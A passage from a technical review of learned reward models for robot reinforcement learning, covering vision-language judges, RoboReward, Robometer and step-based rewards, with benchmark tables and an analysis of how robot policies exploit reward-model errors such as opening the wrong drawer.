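| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.5% | 74.4% |

More frames might have helped, and the videos differ from those in FailBench, so the two studies don't measure how much models have improved. They do show that accuracy on one robot is a poor predictor of accuracy on another. Some videos may also be impossible to judge. A person who labelled 200 recordings from the robotics community couldn't tell in 65 of them whether the robot had succeeded.

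A judge with 78% accuracy can give a poor training signal when the policy rarely succeeds. Suppose a policy succeeds in 10 of 100 rollouts, and the judge is right about 78% of successes and 78% of failures. The judge rewards about 8 successes and 20 failures, so more than two thirds of the rewards go to failures.

Real judges' errors are often more one-sided than this. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, concludes that learned judges tend to mistake failures for successes. In one experiment it describes, a zero-shot judge with a generic instruction accepted 26.1% of failed attempts at moving a can. Adjusting the instruction with three demonstrations lowered that to 0% on the same clips, but the judge then recognised only 68.8% of the successes. In another experiment, adding one log line with a claim of progress raised judges' error rates by 10 to 35 percentage points compared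 with adding a neutral line. A warning that the log might be wrong removed most of this increase.

A judge may also fail to give a usable verdict. In one test in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 gave none on 134 of 2,400 queries, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 always gave one. A training system needs a rule for missing verdicts, because treating them as failures would penalise the robot regardless of what it was doing.

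Vision-language models still find it harder to score progress than to judge success. *D&A* (2026) reports that frontier models, when simply asked for progress, act as success detectors and give little credit for partial completion, so the reward is sparse again. The paper instead has the model describe what happens in the scene and then score the description against an explicit rubric. With this change and no further training, the scores matched or beat those of trained reward models and were good enough for reinforcement learning.

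*RoboValue* (Liu, Du et al., 2026) tested general-purpose and specially trained models on 35 tasks, using recordings of mistakes and of successful and failed recoveries. Some models that tracked forward progress well responded poorly when the robot undid its work. In some of the paper's examples, scores rise while a video plays backwards. Even models that estimated progress well had trouble recognising that a robot had recovered from a mistake. A robot trained on such scores could lose its grip on a drawer handle, grip it again and receive no reward for the recovery.

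## Reward models trained on data from many robots

General-purpose vision-language models learn mostly from internet pictures and text, which include few robots. Further training on robot recordings should make them better at evaluating robot behavior, and a single model could supply rewards for many robots and tasks. But robot recordings mostly show successes. For example, Open X-Embodiment contains about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot, which are useful for training a policy by imitation.

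A reward model also has to recognise failures. If every training video deserves the top score, a model can fit the data perfectly by giving that score to every video.

### Turning successes into failures

Lee and colleagues built the RoboReward dataset by making failures out of successful recordings, without filming anything new. Hindsight experience replay changes the goal so that a failed attempt counts as a success, and they did the opposite:

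1. A language model corrects the spelling of the original instructions, such as "palce dishes in the dish rack".
2. GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans other tasks that the same video would complete only partly or not at all. A smaller model then writes one new instruction for each score from 1 to 4.
3. A program cuts the successful video short at set points and keeps the original instruction.
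4. GPT-5 mini checks every new example, and the program discards those whose score doesn't fit the video.

For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, the new instruction might be to put the pepper on a shelf, which counts as partial progress because the robot did move the pepper. An instruction to clean the pot would get the lowest score. The scores depend only on how the video ends:

| Score | Final state |
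|---|---|
| 1 | No change that matters for the task |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet |
| 4 | One minor requirement is unmet |
| 5 | Everything is as the instruction demands |

The shortened videos need checking because they can show different amounts of progress. The smooth drawer video from an earlier section ends with the drawer half open if it is cut after frame 7, but with the drawer shut and the gripper on the handle if it is cut after frame 4. If a recording continues after the drawer is open, even a shortened version may show a complete success.

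Real failures come from RoboArena, a project in which people test policies on one type of robot arm and score each attempt from 0 to 100. Lee and colleagues converted these scores to the five levels. RoboArena supplies 7,337 of the 45,072 training examples, about one in six.

They used these examples to train two versions of the open model Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to score a whole rollout from 1 to 5. They chose this scale after a simulation experiment. Policies trained on a learned progress score improved almost as fast as those trained on the true reward, while a learned yes-or-no judgement worked much less well. Five levels worked about as well as a continuous score.

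### What the benchmark measures

RoboRewardBench, the test set, has 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot, with tasks that don't appear in the training data. It measures the *mean absolute error*, the average distance between the predicted score $\hat r_i$ and the correct score $r_i$:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat r_i - r_i|$$

If all five scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models, including these:

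| Model | Error over all sources | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, without the extra training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

The ranking, from January 2026, predates GPT-6 Astra and the other models that Chen tested as judges of success. Google trained the last model in the table on robot data and intended it for estimating progress, but it came only 11th.

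The overall error gives equal weight to each of 23 data sources, so RoboArena provides more than a third of the test examples but counts for about 4% of the result. The other 22 sources originally consisted of successful demonstrations, so their failures are synthetic and were generated by the same process as those in the training data. The extra training cut the 8B model's error by 25% overall but by 9% on RoboArena, where the failures are real.

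GPT-5 mini's second place may also overstate its ability. It planned the synthetic failures and rejected examples whose scores it judged incorrect, so the test contains fewer cases that it would get wrong. One person checked each test example, but was also shown GPT-5 mini's reasons for accepting the score, which may have influenced the decision. GPT-5 mini beat the larger GPT-5 overall but did slightly worse than the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B on RoboArena.

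Errors also differ greatly between robots, which an average doesn't show. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place tasks and 1.39 on a set in which two arms handle a towel.

To find out how much the synthetic failures helped, Lee and colleagues left some of them out and retrained the 4B model:

| Training data | Error over all sources | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
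| No shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No synthetic failures at all | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Without synthetic failures, the only failures in training came from RoboArena's robot. A model can fit that data by scoring RoboArena videos properly and giving every video of another robot a 5, which may be why the overall error rose so much. The synthetic failures made almost no difference to the error on RoboArena. They clearly help a model recognise other synthetic failures on many robots, but this experiment doesn't measure how much they help with real failures on those robots.

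### RoboReward on a physical arm

A test on a physical arm provides better evidence, because the failures there come from a policy that is still learning. The two tasks were to pull out a drawer and to move a toy monkey onto a yellow towel. The arm's policy had learned from demonstrations but rarely succeeded at either. Lee and colleagues then trained it for 6,000 steps on each task with one of three rewards, given at the end of each rollout, and ran 20 test trials:

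| Source of the reward | Move the monkey | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Neither task was in RoboReward's training data, so these results suggest that its scores carry over to new tasks. With 20 trials, the gap between 80% and 90% on the drawer task is only two successes. The gap between RoboReward and Gemini is larger and appears on both tasks.

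Some of Gemini's errors were basic. It gave 5 out of 5 to a rollout in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the drawer opened. When the researchers asked it to describe the first video, it wrote that the fingers closed around the handle and the arm pulled. It described the objects correctly but gave the usual sequence of events instead of the one in the video.

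Of the two models, the one that had scored higher on the benchmark also gave the better reward. In simulation, Lee and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of policies trained with it. But their benchmark only tests scores for finished attempts. Robometer is designed to score every frame, and a model that does well on the benchmark may still be poor at that.

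### Learning from failures without scoring them

It is hard to say how much progress a failed attempt made at each moment. If a robot lifts a marker, carries it towards a pen holder and drops it, its progress rises and then falls by an uncertain amount. It is much easier to say that this attempt went worse than one in which the marker ended up in the holder. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) used such comparisons to train a reward model on failures without progress labels.

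Their model, Robometer, is based on the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. During training it receives an instruction and two videos, each reduced to eight frames so that the length of a video doesn't give away which is better. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}$$

The *preference loss* is again $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the better video.

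The *progress loss* applies to the frames of the first video when that video has progress labels. Frames from successful demonstrations are labeled $t/T$. The model predicts a probability for each of ten progress levels, and the reward is the average level, weighted by these probabilities.

The *success loss* trains the model to predict whether the task is complete at each frame. Most frames come before completion, so training gives extra weight to frames where the task is complete. Training also leaves out frames just before completion because they are too ambiguous.

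A real failure without a score therefore contributes only through comparisons. This is the same kind of information that RL-VLM-F and CoRe get from a vision-language model, but here the comparisons come from existing data and don't require anyone to query a model. Liang and colleagues construct them in three ways:

- Two attempts at the same task form a pair if one went better, such as a demonstration and a failure.
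- Two videos of different tasks form a pair under the instruction for one of them. The other video loses, and its progress label is 0 throughout.
- A successful video forms a pair with a version of itself that partly or entirely runs backwards, the trick introduced by ReWiND.

Robometer's formula for preferences also differs from the usual Bradley-Terry formula, which scores each video separately and then compares the scores. Robometer processes both videos together, so it can compare details directly. In a ranking test described below, where 1 is perfect, joint processing scored 0.64, compared with 0.33 for separate scoring.

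### A million recordings, still mostly successes

The training data, called RBM-1M, contains 1,059,370 recordings from 21 types of robot, as well as videos of people. That total counts different camera views and instructions separately. For example, 34,098 long recordings of one two-armed robot became 216,911 items, because the researchers also included each smaller step as a separate task.

Only about 140,000 of the million items, or 13%, come from datasets that the paper lists as mixing good and bad attempts. Nearly three quarters of those are from simulators, which leaves about 38,000 recordings of physical robots, or less than 4% of the total, and some of these are successes. Even the largest collection made with failures in mind therefore contains few failures by physical robots.

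Liang and colleagues tested the model on new recordings from three universities, using two measures. The first, a version of VOC, is the correlation between predicted progress and time in successful videos. The second, *Kendall's tau*, measures how well the final rewards rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. Tau is the number of pairs of attempts in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order.

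| Model | Correlation with time | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GVL with GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Robometer, trained on RBM-1M | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Robometer's lead when trained on RoboReward's data suggests that its training method helps, not just its larger dataset. This version also had an error of 0.75 on RoboRewardBench, compared with 0.85 for RoboReward 4B, which has the same size and base model.

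Another experiment removed parts of the method. When trained only to predict progress, the model had a correlation with time of 0.93 but a ranking score of 0.31. Adding comparisons without failed recordings raised the ranking score to 0.54, and adding the failed recordings raised it to 0.64. The correlation with time stayed between 0.93 and 0.95. As with ReWiND, testing only on successful videos would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

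Removing the reversed videos lowered the ranking score from 0.64 to 0.48, a larger drop than removing either of the other kinds of pair caused. The pretrained model also matters a great deal, since a 500-million-parameter network with ReWiND's design scored 0.01 after training on the same data.

### Robometer in training

Liang and colleagues then used Robometer to train a robot arm on a cluttered table. The arm's policy, π0, had already learned from a large set of demonstrations. The learning algorithm kept π0 fixed and learned to choose its normally random inputs, since different inputs lead to different movements. RoboReward was tested with the same type of algorithm.

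The first task was to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on the table. The second was to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put on the lid. Each run lasted 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, and each result comes from 20 trials:

| Task | Before training | With RoboReward 4B | With Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl onto the table | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Corn in the pot, then the lid | 20% | 20% | 70% |

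The reward model also determined when a rollout had succeeded and should end and, in the corn task, when the robot should move on to the lid. A false positive therefore rewarded a failure and cut the attempt short. RoboReward produced many false positives, often when the robot had picked up the wrong object.

This comparison puts RoboReward at a disadvantage because Lee and colleagues trained it to score finished rollouts, and the experiment also used it on unfinished ones. The gap shows that a model for finished rollouts can be a poor choice for continuous rewards, but it doesn't measure how well each model does the job it was designed for. A person still had to put the objects back between attempts.

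Robometer can also detect failures without training a policy. On 100 attempts by another robot arm, 70 of them failures, it had an average F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines the share of failures a method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. RoboReward 4B scored 0.74 and GPT-5 mini 0.33, even though GPT-5 mini came second on RoboRewardBench. The detector looks for inconsistent rewards over time, which a benchmark of final scores doesn't test.

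Liang and colleagues acknowledge that eight frames may leave out a key event in a long task, and that images may not show a weak grip until the object falls.

### Three separate rewards from time labels

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) went back to taking labels only from the order of frames. They collected videos of successful attempts or demonstrations from 24 sources, including robots, people and simulators, and labelled 11 evenly spaced frames from each video from 0 to 1. They trained three separate versions of Qwen3-VL 8B. One estimates progress, one judges whether the task is complete, and one picks which of two frames is closer to the goal.

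Training helped only modestly. The average error in progress fell from 0.378 to 0.302, and accuracy at judging completion rose from 69.23% to 69.38%. If the test frames were spread evenly over the 11 labels, always answering 0.5 would give a lower error of 0.273. The model may still be helpful, since a constant answer would be useless as a reward, but its high error shows how hard it is to read time from a single image.

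In simulation, Wu and colleagues started with a policy that succeeded in 55.6% of rollouts and trained it further on different rewards:

| Reward | Success after training |
|---|---|
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |
| Large Reward Model, progress | 58.9% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
| All three Large Reward Models added together | 55.3% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |

Even the simulator's own reward improved the policy by only 5 percentage points, so good reward models are hard to tell apart in this experiment. Wu and colleagues also trained only one policy with each reward, so another run could easily change the order of rewards whose results differ by one or two points.

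They found larger effects on two physical robots. For each of four tasks, they collected 60 rollouts, scored the frames, and retrained the policy to imitate the best rollouts. They repeated the best ones in the training data, cut middling ones off soon after their highest score, and threw the worst away. Each percentage below comes from 60 trials:

| Task | Before | Scored by unmodified Qwen3-VL | Scored by Large Reward Model |
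|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Can onto a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pull a tissue from its box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

The specialised model improved performance on all four tasks, while the unmodified one reduced it on two. The tissue task improved most with either model. At a success rate of 8%, its 60 rollouts probably included only about five successes, and finding and repeating those may have been enough to produce the improvement. As in the physical tests of GVL and TOPReward, no policy searched for actions that exploit errors in the scores.

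### Mistakes followed by recovery

Large Reward Models learn only from time, and Robometer imitates setbacks by reversing videos. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues published a dataset that includes real mistakes. It shows one robot doing two tasks: turning parcels over to show their labels, and scanning medicine bottles and putting them in a basket. Mistakes occur in 263 of the 3,156 recordings, mainly in the bottle task, where a person sometimes corrected a policy as it ran. The marked mistakes total about 12 minutes of the 15.7 hours recorded.

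Every recording in the dataset ends in success. A model can learn from these recordings how progress falls and recovers, but none shows an attempt that never recovers.

Their progress model, REMORA, keeps a memory of earlier frames so that it can distinguish stages that look alike. The memory consists of eight vectors for each camera. At each new frame, the model combines the old memory $M_{t-1}$ with the current image to propose new contents $C_t$, and a learned gate $G_t$ between 0 and 1 decides how much to replace:

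$$M_t = (1 - G_t)\, M_{t-1} + G_t\, C_t$$

The model then rescales the result. If one entry in the memory is 0.2, its proposed replacement is 1.0, and the gate is 0.1, the new entry before rescaling is 0.28. Because a gate near 0 changes the memory only slightly, the model can preserve a sign of an early event, such as a successful scan, for a long time without storing the whole video.

REMORA also uses its previous estimate to choose between stages that it can't tell apart, instead of averaging over them. Take the earlier example of a robot putting four identical blocks into a closed box. Suppose the model gives a 45% probability that the task is 25% complete and a 55% probability that it is 75% complete. The average is 52.5%, which matches neither stage. The most likely value is 75%, but if the previous estimate was 27%, such a large jump is implausible. REMORA picks 25%, the probability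 peak closest to its previous estimate. This keeps the estimates steady and still lets them fall after the robot makes a mistake, but it could also keep the model on the wrong stage if an earlier estimate was wrong.

On the bottle task, this rule gave an average error of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the median of the predicted distribution. SARM, an earlier model that also uses stage labels, had an error of 3.5 points and ordered the moments within an attempt slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.978 against 0.959.

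The evidence for the memory comes from the parcel task, where REMORA's error was 1.10 points, compared with 1.14 for a version that received four frames from the last three seconds in place of the memory. Only one of the 196 parcel recordings in the test contains a mistake, so this comparison provides little evidence about whether the memory helps during recovery from mistakes. Wang and colleagues also didn't train a policy on either model's estimates, so they haven't shown whether these improvements lead to better rewards.

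### Keeping count of the steps

*RoboStep*, published in November 2026, uses a simpler form of memory, a counter. Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStep*, have a language model divide a task into steps and write a short reward program for each. Only the program for the current step is active. At certain moments, a vision-language model receives camera images and a description of the finished step, and decides whether the robot can move on. Leaving out some safety terms, the reward is

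$$r_t = D_{z_t} + b_{z_t} e_t, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t + e_t$$

where $z_t$ is the number of the current step, $D_{z_t}$ is the dense reward for that step, and $e_t$ is 1 when the vision-language model accepts the step as finished and 0 otherwise. The bonus $b_{z_t}$ is paid at that moment.

For the coffee that needs two spoonfuls of sugar, the counter would record that the first spoonful is in the cup, even though the image looks the same. The counter also makes setbacks easier to handle, because the system can move it back if the robot undoes a step. But the system should then also take back the bonus for that step, or the robot could keep undoing and redoing the step to collect the bonus again.

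The policy needs the counter as well. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied whether the rewards were active one step at a time or all at once, and whether the policy received the step number. They used the simulator's exact state to decide when a step was finished. These are the average success rates:

| Rewards | Policy receives the step number | Policy doesn't receive it |
|---|---|---|
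| One step at a time | 68% | 47% |
| All at once | 43% | 40% |

If the policy is not given the step number, the same movement in what looks like the same situation can earn different rewards at different steps.

They then trained policies from scratch on 75 simulated tasks and compared RoboStep with several models that estimate overall progress. One of these was SOLE-R1, another 2026 model, which estimates progress at every time step:

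| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| Benchmark's own reward | 67.0% |
| RoboStep, with exact rules for finishing a step | 58.8% |
| RoboStep, with a vision-language model | 49.0% |
| SOLE-R1 | 11.8% |
| Sparse reward for finishing the task | 8.8% |
| RoboReward | 8.1% |
| Large Reward Model, progress | 6.5% |
| TOPReward | 4.5% |
| Robometer | 4.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that vision-language models are better used to check whether a step is finished than to estimate overall progress. The gap in the table supports this less strongly than its size suggests, because part of it comes from a difference in inputs. RoboStep's dense rewards are programs that use exact positions and distances from the simulator, while the progress models have to work from images.

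The results are also consistent with Robometer's success on a physical arm, because a reward model can help improve an existing skill even if it is nearly useless for teaching one from scratch. The arm's policy already succeeded in 20% of attempts, so the reward only had to help it choose among reasonable movements. An untrained policy moves almost at random, and its movements resemble little in the recordings that these models learned from.

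The vision-language model outperformed exact rules on tasks with cloth and liquids, which are hard to describe in numbers. For cloth and other soft objects, the success rate was 32% with the model and 27% with exact rules. For liquids, it was 52% with the model and 40% with exact rules.

### Where people remain in the data

With RoboReward or Robometer, someone who wants a reward for a new task only has to describe it, because people have already done a lot of work on other tasks. Many of the successful recordings in the models' training data show a person steering a robot. In RoboArena, people also chose the tasks and scored the attempts, which gave both models some of their few examples of real failures.

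Liang and colleagues had to correct the endings of recordings because operators often let the camera run after finishing a task. They watched ten recordings from each source, marked when the task was complete, and applied the result to the whole source, which took about two minutes per source. Where the endings varied too much, as in one collection of 108,118 recordings of a two-armed robot, they used the recordings only for comparisons.

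Fully automatic data needed more cleaning. In SOAR, one of the sources, a vision-language model chose the robot's tasks and judged the results. Many of these tasks were impossible or already under way when the recording began, and some of the judgements were wrong. Another model filtered out 45% of the recordings, after the researchers tuned its instructions on a small set they checked by hand.

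## What happens when a robot optimises a learned reward

Tests on recordings show how a reward model scores existing behaviour. A policy in training produces new behaviour and does more of whatever scores well, including behaviour that the reward model scores highly by mistake. *Reward hacking* means gaining reward through such mistakes without doing the intended task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the difference between the reward that people want and the substitute that the algorithm maximises.

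### High reward without success

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a nut and fit it onto a peg. The reward came from Qwen3-VL-8B, an unmodified vision-language model, which labelled the video 1 for success or 0 for failure. Over five training runs, the reward kept rising as if training were going well, but the policy never completed the task. Qwen3-VL-8B often gave a 1 when the arm had only picked up the nut, and the policy learned to exploit errors like this.

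Their repair, Demo2Reward, leaves the model unchanged and rewrites its instruction before training starts:

1. A program cuts each of 3 to 10 demonstrations into clips that all start at the beginning and end one frame later each time. Each clip has a label for whether the task is complete at its end.
2. A second vision-language model receives a demonstration, the current instruction and some of the judge's mistakes, and writes a new instruction.
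3. The judge scores the clips using the new instruction, which replaces the old one if it does better.
4. The program repeats the last two steps 100 times.

The measure of a good instruction is

$$\text{TNR} + 0.01 \times \text{TPR}$$

where TNR is the share of incomplete clips that the judge rejects and TPR is the share of complete clips that it accepts. The small weight on TPR reflects the view that rewarding a failure does more harm than missing a success. In the can-moving experiment mentioned earlier, the best new instruction eliminated the false positives and raised this measure from 0.749 to 1.007.

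An instruction that makes the judge reject everything would score 1, almost as much, and once the search finds one, it rarely moves on to a better instruction. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore ran ten searches of 1.5 to 4 hours each and kept the best result. Some of the new instructions are odd. One describes a blue stick as red, apparently because the stick looks red to the model when the gripper is in the way.

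In four simulated tasks, the new instructions raised success rates by up to 40% over the original ones. Policies trained with the true reward succeeded only about 60–80% of the time, and those trained with RoboReward almost never succeeded. On a physical arm, Demo2Reward was tested on a single task, putting a lid on a pot, with three training runs. It did about as well as a handwritten success test, and after around 100 episodes its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

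The incomplete clips all come from successful demonstrations, so they show a robot on its way to the right result. None shows the robot dropping the can or picking up something else. The judge rejected every incomplete clip, but that is weak evidence that it will reject the failures that a policy produces on its own.

### More successes and more wrong drawers

Comparing the reward with the true success rate would have revealed the problem in the nut example, but it would not reveal a failure that Luo and colleagues found in their drawer task. In that task, the upper drawer starts partly open. They count a rollout as a *wrong-object failure* if the robot fails to open the middle drawer and pulls the upper one more than 20 millimetres further out.

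They began with a policy that had learned by imitation and trained it on Robometer's estimate, from eight video frames, of the probability of success at the end of each rollout. As a control, they trained the same policy on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. They then tested every policy from the same 512 starting conditions. Before training, 17.2% of rollouts succeeded and 14.1% were wrong-object failures. The table shows the changes in percentage points:

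| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's completion measure | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Only the reward differed between these runs, so the reward caused the extra wrong-object failures. These failures occurred in all five runs with Robometer and all three with RoboReward. Liang and colleagues had found that RoboReward often gives top scores for handling the wrong object, and their own model had the same weakness in these runs.

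Their published recipe subtracts 1 from the reward at every time step and ends the rollout once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer rollouts, this test ended 89% of the wrong-object failures but only 73% of the successes. It also ended the wrong-object failures about 60 steps sooner on average than the successes, so the robot avoided many of those penalties by opening the wrong drawer.

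The rise in success is also less impressive than it looks. Success rose by 10.0 points across all eight of Luo and colleagues' runs with Robometer, but about half of that came from rollouts in which the robot opened both drawers. Successes that left the upper drawer alone rose by 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 for the simulator's measure.

A second set of runs used another drawer layout and a policy that had already trained on both reward models. The researchers compared rollouts from the same starting conditions before and after training on Robometer. Of the rollouts that had previously failed without opening the wrong drawer, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Most of the new wrong-object failures therefore replaced attempts that had achieved little.

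Under a stricter definition that Wang and colleagues also cite, reward hacking requires the true return to fall. If only the middle drawer matters, these runs don't qualify, because success rose. They may qualify if opening the wrong drawer does harm. That harm may be small in a kitchen, but a similar mistake could be serious for a robot that hands out medicine bottles.

The effect also appeared on a physical arm. Luo and colleagues took three policies trained in simulation with each reward and ran each one 40 times, alongside 120 trials of the original policy:

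| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's measure | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two rewards differ by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The difference in success is too small to tell them apart. No policy was trained on the physical robot, so these trials show that the bad habit transfers from simulation, but not how fast it would develop in physical training.

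### Why overall accuracy hid the problem

A common measure of a reward model's accuracy is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. On rollouts from the original policy, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850.

The 424 failures in that test consisted of 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others. The overall AUROC is an average over the two groups, weighted by their size:

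$$0.850 = \frac{72}{424} \times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424} \times 0.914$$

Robometer was good at telling successes from ordinary failures, such as those in which neither drawer moved much, but barely better than chance at telling successes from wrong-object failures. If it had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76.

On the second drawer layout, the learned reward tended to score wrong-object failures higher. Among 20,992 rollouts from before, during and after training, 13 of the 16 highest-scoring were wrong-object failures. The overall AUROC was still 0.813.

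Luo and colleagues changed the instruction and scored the same videos again to find out what Robometer was responding to. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell to almost zero, so they do depend on the kind of task. With "open the top drawer", successful openings of the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while failed attempts that opened the top drawer instead averaged 0.60. RoboReward made the same error. Both models reward opening a drawer, largely regardless of which drawer the instruction names.

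### How training reweights a policy's rollouts

A short calculation explains why both kinds of rollout became more common. Many training methods maximise reward while penalising departures from the starting policy. Let $\pi_0(\tau)$ be the probability of rollout $\tau$ before training, $\pi(\tau)$ its probability afterwards, and $r(\tau)$ its score. The objective is

$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\, r(\tau) - \beta \sum_\tau \pi(\tau) \log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

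The second sum is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which is 0 if nothing has changed, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Making rollout $\tau$ slightly more likely changes the objective at a rate of

$$r(\tau) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)} - \beta$$

At the best policy, this rate must be the same for every rollout. Otherwise, shifting some probability from a rollout with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would improve the objective. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for $\pi(\tau)$ gives

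$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Training therefore multiplies the probability of each rollout by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

For the drawer, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for other failures. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the rule gives:

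| Outcome | Share before | Average score | Multiplier | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% |

The learned reward scores successes higher than wrong-object failures, but it scores both far above the other failures, which make up most of what the policy does. Both therefore become more common during training, while the other failures become rarer. In the actual training runs, success reached about 27% and wrong-object failures 25%.

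Giving every rollout in a group its average score is a simplification, because high scores count for more than low ones. If half the other failures scored 0 and half scored 0.36, their average would still be 0.18, but their average multiplier would be 1.53 instead of 1.43. Luo and colleagues avoided this by reweighting all 512 rollouts individually, with $\beta$ chosen to match the rise in reward during training. They predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2, and the measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. Reweighting can't account for new behaviour the policy learns, so it predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

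When the penalty is strong, training changes the policy only slightly, and an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the overall average. A weaker penalty allows more optimisation and makes the highest scores matter most. On the second drawer layout, wrong-object failures averaged 0.70 and successes 0.63. Using average scores again, the rule gives:

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Success | Wrong-object failures |
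|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 46% |
| 0.02 | 4% | 96% |

Success first rises and then collapses, as in the abstract environments of Karwowski and colleagues. Success also collapsed in a drawer experiment with a simpler algorithm, which could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random inputs to the policy. In two runs on Robometer's scores, successes out of 64 fell from 12 to 4 in one run and from 10 to 4 in the other, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53.

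Stopping early prevents the collapse but not the increase in wrong-object failures. In the second drawer layout, these failures were already slightly more common after 10 of the 40 training rounds, and they kept increasing as success increased.

### Checking a reward before training

The rule needs only rollouts from the starting policy, so Luo and colleagues turned it into a test that someone can run before training:

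1. Run the starting policy and record its rollouts.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all of them with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the rollouts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

For the drawer, a wrong-object failure can replace any other rollout, so its score should be compared with the overall average. Robometer scores these failures at 0.61, well above its average of 0.32, and RoboReward scores them at 0.95, above its average of 0.79.

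For cube stacking, the test has to make a different comparison, between correct and wrong stacks. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so swapping the two cubes usually changed which one it stacked. A wrong stack therefore mainly replaced a correct one.

Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with a cube from the second of the two positions, whichever cube was there. With an almost identical red decoy in that position, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, so the researchers predicted that training would increase wrong stacks. They predicted no increase with the cubes swapped. They also predicted none when training mixed the near-red decoy with a blue one, because Robometer's preference for the target over the blue cube outweighed its preference for the second position.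 They made all three predictions before training:

| Placement | Prediction | Wrong stacks before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target in first position, near-red decoy | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Target in second position, near-red decoy | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target in first position, near-red or blue decoy | No increase | 18% | 0% |

Success rose above 80% in both placements where wrong stacks disappeared. In the middle row, the policy did well partly because the target happened to be in the position that Robometer favoured. Measuring success only in that placement would be a poor test of whether the robot had learned from the reward to pick the right cube.

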